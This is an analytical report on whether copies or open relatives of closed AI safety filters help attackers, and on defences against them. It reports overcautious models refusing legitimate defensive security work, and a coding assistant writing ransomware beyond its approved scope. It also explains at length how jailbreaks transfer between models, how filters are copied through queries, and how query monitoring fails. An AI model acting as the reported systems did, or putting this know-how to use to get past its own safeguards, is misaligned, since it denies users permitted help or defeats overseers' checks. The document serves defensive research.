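The best argument for openness is that attackers already have many stand-ins for closed guards, so one more may add almost nothing. Open guards also allow useful outside research. Because McKenzie and colleagues could run existing open guards themselves, they were able to show that simple attacks defeated every one they tested, and they published their own defence for others to examine. They object only to releasing guards that are closely related to a closed one. A developer could satisfy both sides by releasing a guard with a separate base model and separate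 data, but it would have to pay for two systems and might put its best data into the private one.

The disagreement is over how much more a close relative helps an attacker than the guards anyone can already download. A developer could measure this privately by collecting inputs that defeat the proposed release and inputs that defeat the best unrelated open guard, then trying both sets on the production filter. If 30% of the first set and 28% of the second got through, the release would add little risk. If the figures were 30% and 5%, FAR.AI's advice would look right. The test would need a fair number of inputs, because with 200 in each set a rate of 30% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

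The benefit of releasing a new guard also needs to be compared with that of existing open guards. Small companies would lose little if the developer kept the new guard private and it would have let through nearly as much harmful content as HaloGuard or Qwen3Guard. OpenAI has already scored Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard on the same texts, so it could start by publishing how often they made the same mistake.

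## When an attack found on a replica works on the real system

Even a high-fidelity replica doesn't help an attacker if the few harmful inputs it lets through don't also get past the original, but a low-fidelity replica can help if it shares a serious weakness with the original.

### Why fidelity is a poor guide to transfer

Suppose a copy and its original each let through a share p of some set of harmful inputs, and r is the correlation between their mistakes: 0 if the mistakes are unrelated, 1 if they are the same. The share of inputs that gets past both is then p² + r·p·(1 − p). Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply a more general form of this formula to two safeguards in one stack. Dividing by p gives the transfer rate, and counting the disagreements gives the fidelity:

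transfer rate = p + r·(1 − p)

fidelity = 1 − 2p·(1 − p)·(1 − r)

| Harmful inputs each lets through (p) | Correlation of mistakes (r) | Fidelity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 98.0% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 99.0% | 50.5% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 76.0% | 70% |

The first two hypothetical copies differ by only one percentage point in fidelity, but attacks transfer from one about fifty times as often as from the other. The third disagrees with its original on nearly a quarter of the inputs, yet most attacks that beat it also beat the original. This is partly because the original is so weak that randomly chosen inputs would beat it 40% of the time.

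Two systems can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared open-weight Qwen and Llama models with closed GPT and Gemini models on four classification tests. Some models had similar predictions and internal representations but differed sharply in which parts of the input had caused the answer. This matters because an attacker changes parts of the input. If one filter blocks a message because it names a chemical and another blocks it because it mentions a quantity, rewording the message to remove the name could get it past the first filter but not the second.

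### The transfer bound

If a copy is close enough to the original on every input the attacker could use, transfer is guaranteed. Let f(x) be the probability that the original gives a harmful answer to input x, and let g(x) be the copy's estimate of that probability. Let M be the highest value of f, which is the success rate of the best available attack. Assume that f(x) and g(x) never differ by more than e, and that the attacker's search finds an input whose score on the copy falls short of the copy's highest score by at most a.

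1. The copy gives the original's best attack a score of at least M − e, so the copy's highest score is at least M − e.
2. The input that the search finds scores at least M − e − a on the copy.
3. The same input can score lower on the original by at most e, so it succeeds there with a probability of at least M − 2e − a.

The copy's error counts twice because the copy may undervalue the best attack and overvalue the one the attacker chooses instead.

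If M = 0.6, a = 0.05 and e = 0.05, the attack is guaranteed to succeed on the original at least 45% of the time. If e is 0.3 instead, the bound is −0.05, which guarantees nothing. A copy that inaccurate could score both the best attack and a useless one at 0.3, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart. With these values of M and a, the bound reaches zero when e is 0.275. The attack may still work beyond that point, but it would need luck or some other resemblance between the two systems.

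The condition on e is much stricter than high fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity in terms of the average squared difference between two systems' scores over a chosen set of inputs. A copy that is exactly right on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and wrong by 1 on the last has an average squared difference of only 0.0001, but e is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A search also tends to make this problem worse because it selects inputs that the copy scores highly, and some of those scores are high only because the copy is wrong.

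If a filter and its copy each make a yes-or-no decision that never changes for a given input, e can only be 0 or 1. A single disagreement on any input available to the attacker makes e equal to 1 and removes the guarantee. The bound is therefore most useful for systems that give graded scores or whose answers to the same input can vary.

Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves the same bound for verifiers, systems that judge from an image alone whether a person or a particular AI model made it. (This is not the Yao who led the attempt to copy three commercial chatbots.) The attacker edits an image so that the verifier accepts a false origin, and the theorem averages the attacker's success over many starting images.

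The algebra carries over to safety filters, but the assumptions are harder to meet. Yao's attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so the copy has to be accurate only on a limited range of inputs. Someone attacking a chatbot can write almost anything, so a copy would have to be accurate over a much larger range. The verifiers that Yao copied most closely also returned numerical scores and used publicly available image features. With full scores and 2,048 queries, the copy's measured error was below one ten-millionth, and attacks prepared on it always worked. A forged image only has to satisfy one verifier, while an attack on a chatbot has to get past several layers and still produce a useful answer. Yao did not test any live commercial service.

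The same experiments show that a poorly matched copy can still be dangerous. When two of the verifiers returned only their top label, the copies were wrong by about the maximum possible amount on at least 5% of the validation images. Attacks prepared on them still worked 75% of the time against one verifier and 100% against the other. When the verifiers could also decline to answer, the copies' measured error was just as large but none of the attacks worked, so the size of the error alone could not be used to identify the dangerous copies.

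### Similar internal representations

The bound explains why a near-perfect copy would be useful, but attacks also transfer between models that were not built as copies of each other. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) traces this to how models represent text internally. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 10,329 test prompts combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak techniques. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

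The team measured the similarity of two models on harmless prompts only. For each of 10,000 prompts, it found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its activations. It then compared the two models' lists of neighbours:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

If two models share 44 of every 100 neighbours on average, their similarity is 44/156, or about 0.28.

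For each of 380 pairs of models, the team checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for pairs with highly similar representations, but it was sometimes good for dissimilar pairs too, so similarity seems to be one route to transfer but not a requirement. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The attacks that were strongest on one model were the most likely to work on a similar one, but this doesn't mean that most of them did.

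The team then made three pairs of models more alike by training one model of each pair on the other's answers to harmless requests, which a developer watching only for harmful requests would not have noticed. In the largest change, the similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

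This experiment is better evidence than the correlations, but the training changed both how the models answered and how they represented text, and either change could have helped the attacks. Angell and colleagues also studied refusals that models learn in training, not separate guard models. They recommend separate filters partly because developers can test and update them independently of the main model.

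*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why similar representations aren't strictly necessary for an attack to transfer. If two networks give identical outputs for every input but represent the inputs differently inside, any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both, which is the case e = 0 in the bound. But a change made directly to the internal activations carries over fully only if the two representations line up in the right way. If one is a random rotation of the other in H dimensions, the average size of the effect that carries over is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, or a little over 1% for H = 4,096.

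Customers of a hosted model can't edit its activations, but the result may explain why attacks that use images often fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when a language model has an added image component, a picture acts more like a change to the activations than like text. They prepared text attacks on two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across those models and tended to be higher when the underlying language models were related.

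The same explanation fits image guards. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) found that images altered to make a guard flag harmless content as unsafe worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were made for, but 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other guards. The paper attributes the gap to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into activations. Yao got more mixed results attacking an image detector whose architecture differed from the stand-in's. Of 117 AI-generated images that the detector had classified correctly, 45 passed as real after editing, but none of 122 real images passed as AI-generated.

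### How specific a model's weaknesses are

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests what an outsider could achieve by repeating a developer's training exactly. For each of 25 sets of training data, the researchers took three models that had been pretrained separately on that data (pretraining is the long first stage of training). They then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

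| What two models share | Correlation of weaknesses | Prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other | Best attack template stays the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | Not given |

The training data made little difference to which prompts worked, but it accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model broke overall. Repeating a run from the same random seed didn't reproduce the weaknesses either. The resulting models correlated at 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the one for a shared run. An outsider who knew a developer's entire dataset and training method would therefore still end up with a model that had partly different weaknesses.

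The 27% understates attackers' chances, because they need only a template that works, not the best one. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked only about 7% less often on a model trained in a separate run on the same data, and about 8% less often on one trained in a separate run on different data.

The first row of the table matters most to anyone deciding whether to release a relative of a private filter. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had nearly identical weaknesses, which supports FAR.AI's warning about close siblings. However, the models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the experiment measured their own refusals. Guard models fine-tuned from a shared base on different safety data could have less similar weaknesses.

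The overlap between models is much smaller for ordinary harmful prompts than for jailbreaks. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 answers from seven open-weight models. Only 8.5% of the roughly 6,000 prompts drew a harmful answer from any model, and only 3.5% of those, about 18 prompts, drew one from all seven. The models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the study included no closed models.

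Evidence that includes closed models is less direct. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the answers of 82 models from 24 providers. Models that answered alike also tended to be vulnerable at similar rates, even when the comparison used only harmless prompts. With 50 prompts per model instead of 2,622, the best method scored 0.94 out of 1 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of models. This broadly agrees with Angell's result, but Helm and colleagues predicted failure rates and did not test whether particular attacks transferred. Attacks may not transfer even between models with the same failure rate, because two models can both fail 20% of the time on entirely different inputs.

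### Other reasons for shared weaknesses

Training data can give guards the same weakness even when they differ in most other ways. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used training sets, including WildGuardMix, a public collection used to train several open guards. In both sets, answers with one superficial feature were almost always labeled "safe". Guards trained on these sets had learned to rely on that feature, and adding it to harmful answers made them miss 16% to 38% of those answers in one test. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers missed about 5%, close to the rate for irrelevant additions.

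The weakness also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. A similar imbalance in their training data could be the cause, but Feng and colleagues couldn't check because the developers haven't disclosed that data. An attacker who found such a flaw in an open guard might find it in a private filter too, even if the two often gave different verdicts. That would depend on whether the private filter's developer had used similar data and failed to correct the imbalance.

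Sometimes an attack works on both systems because of the request it carries, not because the replica resembles the original. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around an open-weight model, using 100 harmful requests. They first ran the same attack twice without a safeguard, and success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. After the researchers accounted for how easily each request worked on the unprotected model, the correlation among pairs without a guard model fell by 71%.

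These correlations measure whether attackers can get the same requests through both safeguards. Because the attacks were made separately for each safeguard, the correlations don't show that the same input would defeat both. They do show that a transfer experiment needs attacks from an unrelated model as a control, which Wallace's translation study included. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no strong link in image classifiers between a stand-in's robustness and how well attacks on it transferred, so a well-defended stand-in isn't necessarily a better one.

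### Transfer between two complete pipelines

Most of these studies tested a single model or guard. FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested a complete pipeline, with an input filter, a model and an output filter. McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks prepared on a stand-in pipeline got harmful answers from a second research pipeline on 33% of test requests.

The replica's filters used a different base model and much simpler instructions than the target's, so the attack's success on the target is evidence that transfer doesn't require a close copy. Preparation took only 15 hours of computing on a professional graphics chip. The researchers had set the target to refuse up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept, which should have made the attack harder.

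Other features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about commercial systems. The target was built from open-weight models, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge were probably much smaller than those in commercial use. The filters also lacked the extensive synthetic training data that Anthropic uses. The requests were all in English and about weapons.

The researchers also used the target itself to prepare the attack. To save time, they checked attempts against its individual components and chose the most promising ones. They expect that an attacker could make this choice using only the pipeline's final answers, but they didn't test this. The 33% result therefore applies to an attacker who gets some feedback from the target, and an attacker who gets none might do worse.

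The researchers also expect this version of the attack to fail against output filters that read an answer as the model generates it, as Anthropic's do. The result shows that transfer between complete pipelines is possible, but it can't be used to estimate the success rate against Claude or ChatGPT.

Testing copies of the layers one at a time wouldn't give a reliable estimate either. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined results from individual safeguards to predict how their full stack would perform, they underestimated the attacker's success in every comparison precise enough to judge. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Results also depended on the type of attack. The guard model let through 3% of requests under one attack and 19% under another.

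### Layers that an offline copy doesn't contain

An outsider can't reproduce account history, human review, bans or later patches by copying a filter, because these depend on events and people at the company.

The effect of account history is the easiest to express in terms of the bound. Suppose the same text succeeds 60% of the time from a trusted account and 10% of the time from one the developer considers risky. If a copy gives each text only one score, the best score here is 0.35, which is off by 0.25 for both accounts. With M = 0.6 and a = 0.05, the guaranteed success rate falls to 5%, even if the copy is otherwise perfect. An attacker could avoid this error by building a separate copy for each type of account, but would first have to know how the developer classifies accounts.

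Human reviewers' judgement varies, and companies publish little about which cases reach them, so an outsider has almost nothing to imitate.

Bans limit the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of success before a ban is

q / (q + (1 − q)·b).

If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has about a 36% chance of succeeding before a ban. Without bans, 20 attempts would give a chance of about 88%. Practicing offline on a replica can offset much of the effect of bans. If it raises the chance that each attempt works to 50%, the chance of success before a ban rises to 83%. The calculation assumes one account and independent attempts, and there seem to be no public figures for the ban rate at any major developer. Bans also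 do little against someone who needs only one answer, because the developer can't take it back.

Later patches to the real system make a replica less accurate. Developers can sometimes fix a weakness quickly. Feng and colleagues, for example, reduced the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a few internal components, without retraining them. Outsiders can also report the weaknesses they find. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

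Safeguards have improved between generations of models. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier tests and several hours in later ones, a roughly 40-fold increase. It still found a way past every system it tested. An attacker with a replica of older safeguards can find weaknesses that the developer has already fixed, and has to test them on the live system to learn which still work.

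## Measures that make replicas less useful, and their costs

Most measures that make a replica less useful also make the product worse for some honest users. Training the filter on private material is the main exception.

### Private data and unreleased base models

FAR.AI recommends training production filters on private data or from an unreleased base model. Customers would notice no difference. The developer bears the cost, which is small if it already has an unreleased model but large if it would have to pretrain one.

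Nobody seems to have published a test of either an unreleased base model or private safety data on a commercial filter. In Chang's experiment, models from separate pretraining runs had less similar weaknesses than models from the same run. An unreleased base should therefore help, though many attacks would still carry over. The experiment used the same safety examples throughout, so it doesn't show whether private safety data would help. Feng's study linked a weakness shared by several guards to an imbalance in public training data, so private data would help only if it didn't have the same imbalance.

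### Limiting and monitoring queries

Someone who copies a filter by querying it has to send many requests, so the developer can cap the number of requests or look for suspicious patterns. API fees alone do little to limit copying, since Yao and colleagues spent less than $85 on their partial copies of chatbots' safeguards. They suggest monitoring queries, withholding or obscuring replies to suspicious requests, and changing the safeguards' rules over time, but they tested none of these measures.

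*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) benchmarks ten defences against extraction under matched conditions. The attacker could send 1,000 queries and saw only the text of the replies. In the defence tests, the original was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the copy started as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark covers six extraction methods but tests each defence against only two or three. Two of these methods draw questions from a fixed pool, mostly real chatbot requests, and differ in how they train the copy. The third generates most of its own questions.

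| Defence | Fixed questions, simple training | Fixed questions, preference training | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three detectors of suspicious queries | Caught 0% to 5% of batches | Not tested | Two caught every batch, one caught none |
| Three ways of altering replies to spoil them as training data | Copy's accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points | Changed by −0.6 to +0.6 points | Changed by −3.5 to +0.4 points |
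| Three hidden marks that a copy should inherit | No clear mark in the copy | No clear mark in the copy | One mark became clearer |
| One test of whether a model is a copy | Scored below all four non-copies | Scored below all four non-copies | Scored above two of the four non-copies |

No defence worked well against every method. The most consistent one, rewriting each reply before release, lowered the copy's accuracy in all three cases, but by less than one percentage point. Another lowered accuracy by 3.5 points against generated questions but slightly raised it in a different case.

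The tests for copying could also lead to false accusations. One test gave equally strong evidence of a hidden mark in two copies made with generated questions, although only one of the copies had been trained on marked replies. The test in the table's last row scored the copy higher than the non-copy in only 17% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

The good results for detecting generated questions are also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues measured false alarms on only four batches of ordinary queries. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

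A cap on queries might not have helped either. In a separate test with Llama models, the simplest method's accuracy stayed at about 61% when the number of queries was raised from 100 to 10,000, and the copy's wording became less like the original's. But the copy started as a capable model from the same family, so it may have had little left to learn.

### What the benchmark means for guard models

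The benchmark's results apply only partly to guard models, because Liu and colleagues copied general models that write long replies. A developer can reword a long reply or hide a statistical mark in it. A filter that returns only "allowed" or "refused" produces no text to reword, so its developer could mislead a copier only by sometimes returning the wrong decision, which would block harmless requests or allow harmful ones. Checking for marks or other signs of copying also requires access to the suspect model, which an attacker who keeps a replica on a private computer won't provide.

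Query detection is more relevant and may work better for filters than it did in the benchmark. Natural-looking questions were hard to detect, but they reveal little about a filter that rarely blocks anything. A copier therefore has to send many harmful or borderline requests, which stand out from ordinary traffic. But security professionals and safety researchers send such requests too, and the benchmark didn't test whether a detector can distinguish these users from a copier.

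Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic among the terms for Claude Fable 5, a widely available Anthropic model, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart.

### Updating the filter

An update can close a weakness before an attacker who found it on a replica can use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of their report. Anthropic suspended access for all users on June 12, and by June 30 it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

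The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. In a separate post on Fable 5's biology filters, Anthropic explains that avoiding both false alarms and misses takes time and repeated tuning, so a developer can't safely change a filter every day to confuse copiers.

Better tooling can speed up some changes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system in which staff release new filter versions as reviewed configuration changes, without redeploying the underlying software. The paper reports that the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of requests and wrongly allows less than 2%, but these figures don't cover attacks spread over several messages.

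An update aimed at one attack leaves most of the filter's decisions unchanged, so an older replica may still reveal other weaknesses. To make the replica useless, the developer would have to change many decisions, and the filter would then block some customer requests that it used to allow.

Anthropic also uses what it calls a safety margin, setting the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless. An attack that only just gets past the filter then mostly reaches material of little use to an attacker. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category, since several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The margin makes many attacks found with a replica less useful even if they transfer to the real filter, but it also blocks more requests from honest users. Forrester quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5's safeguards send users to a weaker model in under 5% of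 sessions.

### Combining filters that fail differently

A second filter helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. An attacker who has copied only one of the filters can't tell which attacks the other will stop.

Filters that work differently don't necessarily complement each other, however. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of seven safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. The guard model alone reduced this to 3% and another safeguard reduced it to 65%, while the other five made no measurable difference. One of those five had blocked every prompt from a different attack. A probe on the model's activations distinguished plain harmful requests from harmless ones well but blocked none of the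 main attack's prompts. Anthropic's probe did improve on its text classifier, so a developer has to test the particular combination.

Every added filter can also block harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused most of a set of harmless requests, although they had set each adjustable threshold to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions.

### Small draft models as an early warning

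Transfer can also help the defender. If an attack written for a large model tends to work on a very small one, the developer can try each prompt on the small model first and see what happens. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, built a safeguard on this idea, which they presented in May. It works as follows:

1. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the user's prompt. The user never sees them.
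2. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, judges each answer together with the prompt.
3. If it marks more than 15% of the answers as unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model.

The draft models had 125 million or 135 million parameters, and the large models had up to 72 billion. An attack doesn't have to work on the draft model every time for the system to refuse. If each draft answer independently has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the system refuses 99.9% of the time. At 20% it refuses 59% of the time, and at 10% only 13%.

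With the better draft model, the share of attacks missed was on average 32.4% lower than with a guard that reads only the prompt, and 17.4% lower than with a guard that also reads the large model's answer. The improvement over the prompt-only guard varied widely, averaging 57% for one kind of attack and less than 8% for another. The 17.4% average has a standard deviation of about 45, so the design probably did worse than the answer-reading guard in some cases.

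Its speed advantage is clearer. It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's full answer took up to 334 seconds in one setting.

The system correctly allowed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only guard. These prompts were general writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would treat someone analysing malware. Blocking 2% of ordinary requests would also be a lot for a commercial service.

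An attacker could copy this safeguard exactly, because the draft models and the guard are all public. Cai and colleagues argue that it would be hard to write a prompt that gets past the draft model and still works on the large one, partly because the two models split text into different units, but the attacks in their main tests targeted only the large models. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping its draft model private.

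### Refusals without reasons

A developer could make every refusal look the same, whichever layer produced it, so that someone building a replica couldn't tell which refusals came from the filter. The wording, format and timing would all have to match, since Hackett and Garraghan used all three to tell filters from models.

But identical messages don't hide which requests the system refuses, and that can be enough to learn from. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict refusals from numerical representations of the prompts, without using the reasons for the refusals. It gave a refused prompt a higher score than an answered one about 83% of the time.

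Honest users need the reasons much more. The prompts in this study were 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the statements of authorisation, the refusal rate for those requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

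A defender who gets a refusal without a reason will naturally explain that the work is legitimate. With the models in the study, that explanation would probably have made another refusal more likely. The exact rates may not apply to current products, and the study measured the models' replies, not separate filters.

The problem can be worse for automated agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, while an agent may fail silently and leave a system exposed.

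Users blocked by a safeguard may switch to another model. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), a security researcher at Cisco's Talos group, describes this happening after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's main hosted model refused to help with the investigation, and switching to an open-weight model caused a delay. Bianco argues that attackers face no such delay because they can choose models that don't refuse. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback.

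A more informative refusal can prevent some of this trouble. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security tester describes being blocked in April by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, over a question about software configuration. The message named the cyber restriction, suggested an older model and linked to an application for fewer restrictions, which a generic error would not have mentioned. The tester applied and got approval within a few days.

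Explaining refusals also helps the developer. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its filters. Users can't report a block they mistake for a technical fault or a poor answer.

Telling users the broad category of a blocked request probably reveals little, because someone who asks for an exploit can already guess that a cyber filter stopped it. Most users wouldn't need a numerical score to appeal the block.

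### Verified identity

Developers can also keep the default filter strict and relax it for users who verify their identity. An attacker with an anonymous account then faces the strict version, and a replica of one version may not accurately predict what the other blocks. Verification also makes bans harder to evade.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 6, 2026:

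| Level | Work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

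OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Vetted defenders get fewer classifier refusals for tasks such as malware analysis and checking software patches, but the classifiers still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

Verification takes users' time and reduces their privacy. Anthropic requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires data retention unless an organisation has an exemption. People on the free plan can't apply, and approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

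Some people find this too much. In November, an engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one, but the safeguards then blocked the fix. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) objects to the wait, the ID check and the data retention. The engineer fixed the problem with an open-weight model instead. This is one person's account, but it shows how a strict default can drive away a customer the programme was meant to help.

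Verification can also let through more than the developer intends. The security tester blocked in April found the identity check weak. Anthropic's approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Code wrote some anyway. The programme had only one level at the time, and Anthropic has since added requirements.

An attacker who stole a verified account would get the looser filter without needing a replica. This is presumably why both companies now require stronger account security. OpenAI has required it since June 1 for individual members who use its most permissive cyber models. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher levels and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on December 15.

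## Whether keeping a safeguard's design secret protects it

Developers keep parts of a filter's design private partly to slow attackers. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of protection since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole the whole system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later said designers should assume that "the enemy knows the system being used." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on this tradition in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* to argue for more openness about AI.

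### Looking for the key in an AI filter

Kerckhoffs and Shannon still expected a system to have one secret. In a cipher, that secret is the key, and anyone may know the method. The key alone can protect the system because it is random, watching the cipher at work reveals practically nothing about the key, and its owner can replace it in seconds. Replacing a leaked key forces the enemy to start again.

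An AI filter has several secrets, but none of them works like this.

| Secret | What ordinary use reveals | What replacing it takes | What an attacker who knew the old one keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Roughly how strict the filter is | A moment, but a stricter setting blocks more honest users | Nearly everything, because the filter still ranks texts in the same order |
| Written rules | The main subjects | New text, new examples and retraining | Most of the rules, because the dangers haven't changed |
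| Training data | Very little directly | New examples and retraining | Any gap that the new data share with the old |
| Weights | A little with each decision | Retraining | Many of the weaknesses |

A filter's weights are the closest thing it has to a secret key, since someone who has them can study the filter in private. But what an attacker learned about the old weights can still be useful after retraining. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, most of the prompts that reliably broke one small model also broke another, even when the two came from separate pretraining runs. Separate filters might share fewer weaknesses, but they would have to share almost none for retraining to be as effective as changing a key.

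Retraining is also slow. Anthropic needed up to 18 days in June 2026 to repair Claude Fable 5's cyber filter.

A hidden random choice would be more like a key. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a defender who protects a path with hidden pits. Between attacks, the defender fills in some pits and digs others, so an intruder's old map is useless. A developer could imitate this by keeping three different filters and secretly picking one at random for each request. An attack that beats only one of the three would then work a third of the time, but an attacker who can try five times would have a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once. Running all three filters on every request would stop that attack, but it would require more computing and cause more false alarms.

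### The case for openness, and the replies

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it operates, but they object to relying on secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had already warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the usual arguments for openness come from software security and may not fit AI. They were writing mainly about research that others could misuse, such as text generators, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to safeguards.

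Advocates of openness argue that attackers will learn the secret anyway. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw makes a system vulnerable whether or not anyone publishes it. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the assumption that hackers can't discover flaws on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. A well-funded state laboratory may gain nothing from a paper on training filters, and a complete beginner can't apply it, so the person who gains most is someone who can fine-tune a model but would never have thought of the method. The claim that attackers would discover a safeguard's details anyway is therefore convincing for anything a few requests would reveal, such as the fact that a filter blocks questions about nerve agents, but not for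 the weights of a hosted filter, which outsiders can't download and have only roughly imitated.

Another argument against secrecy is that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Programmers call this Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through competitions in which every design is public and researchers around the world try to break it before anyone depends on it. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws that are found.

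A developer can pay for some outside scrutiny of a safeguard without publishing its design. Anthropic told the testers of its prototype classifiers how the system was built and offered them money to break it. But the company then decides who tests the safeguard, what they see, and whether to share the results. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of many prominent AI products still prohibit or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities, so uninvited researchers can't easily do this testing themselves.

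For filters, the most important argument is that defenders can act on what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this holds for ordinary software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Many misuses of AI have no such remedy. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch.

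A hosted filter is easier to fix than the people on that telephone call because the developer runs it centrally, and Shevlane and Dafoe count central control as something that makes a solution easy to spread. But the fix is usually incomplete. A good software patch closes the hole, whereas Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 dealt with one technique and caused more false alarms. Similar techniques may still work. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion therefore also applies to filters, mostly because repairs are partial and less because they are slow.

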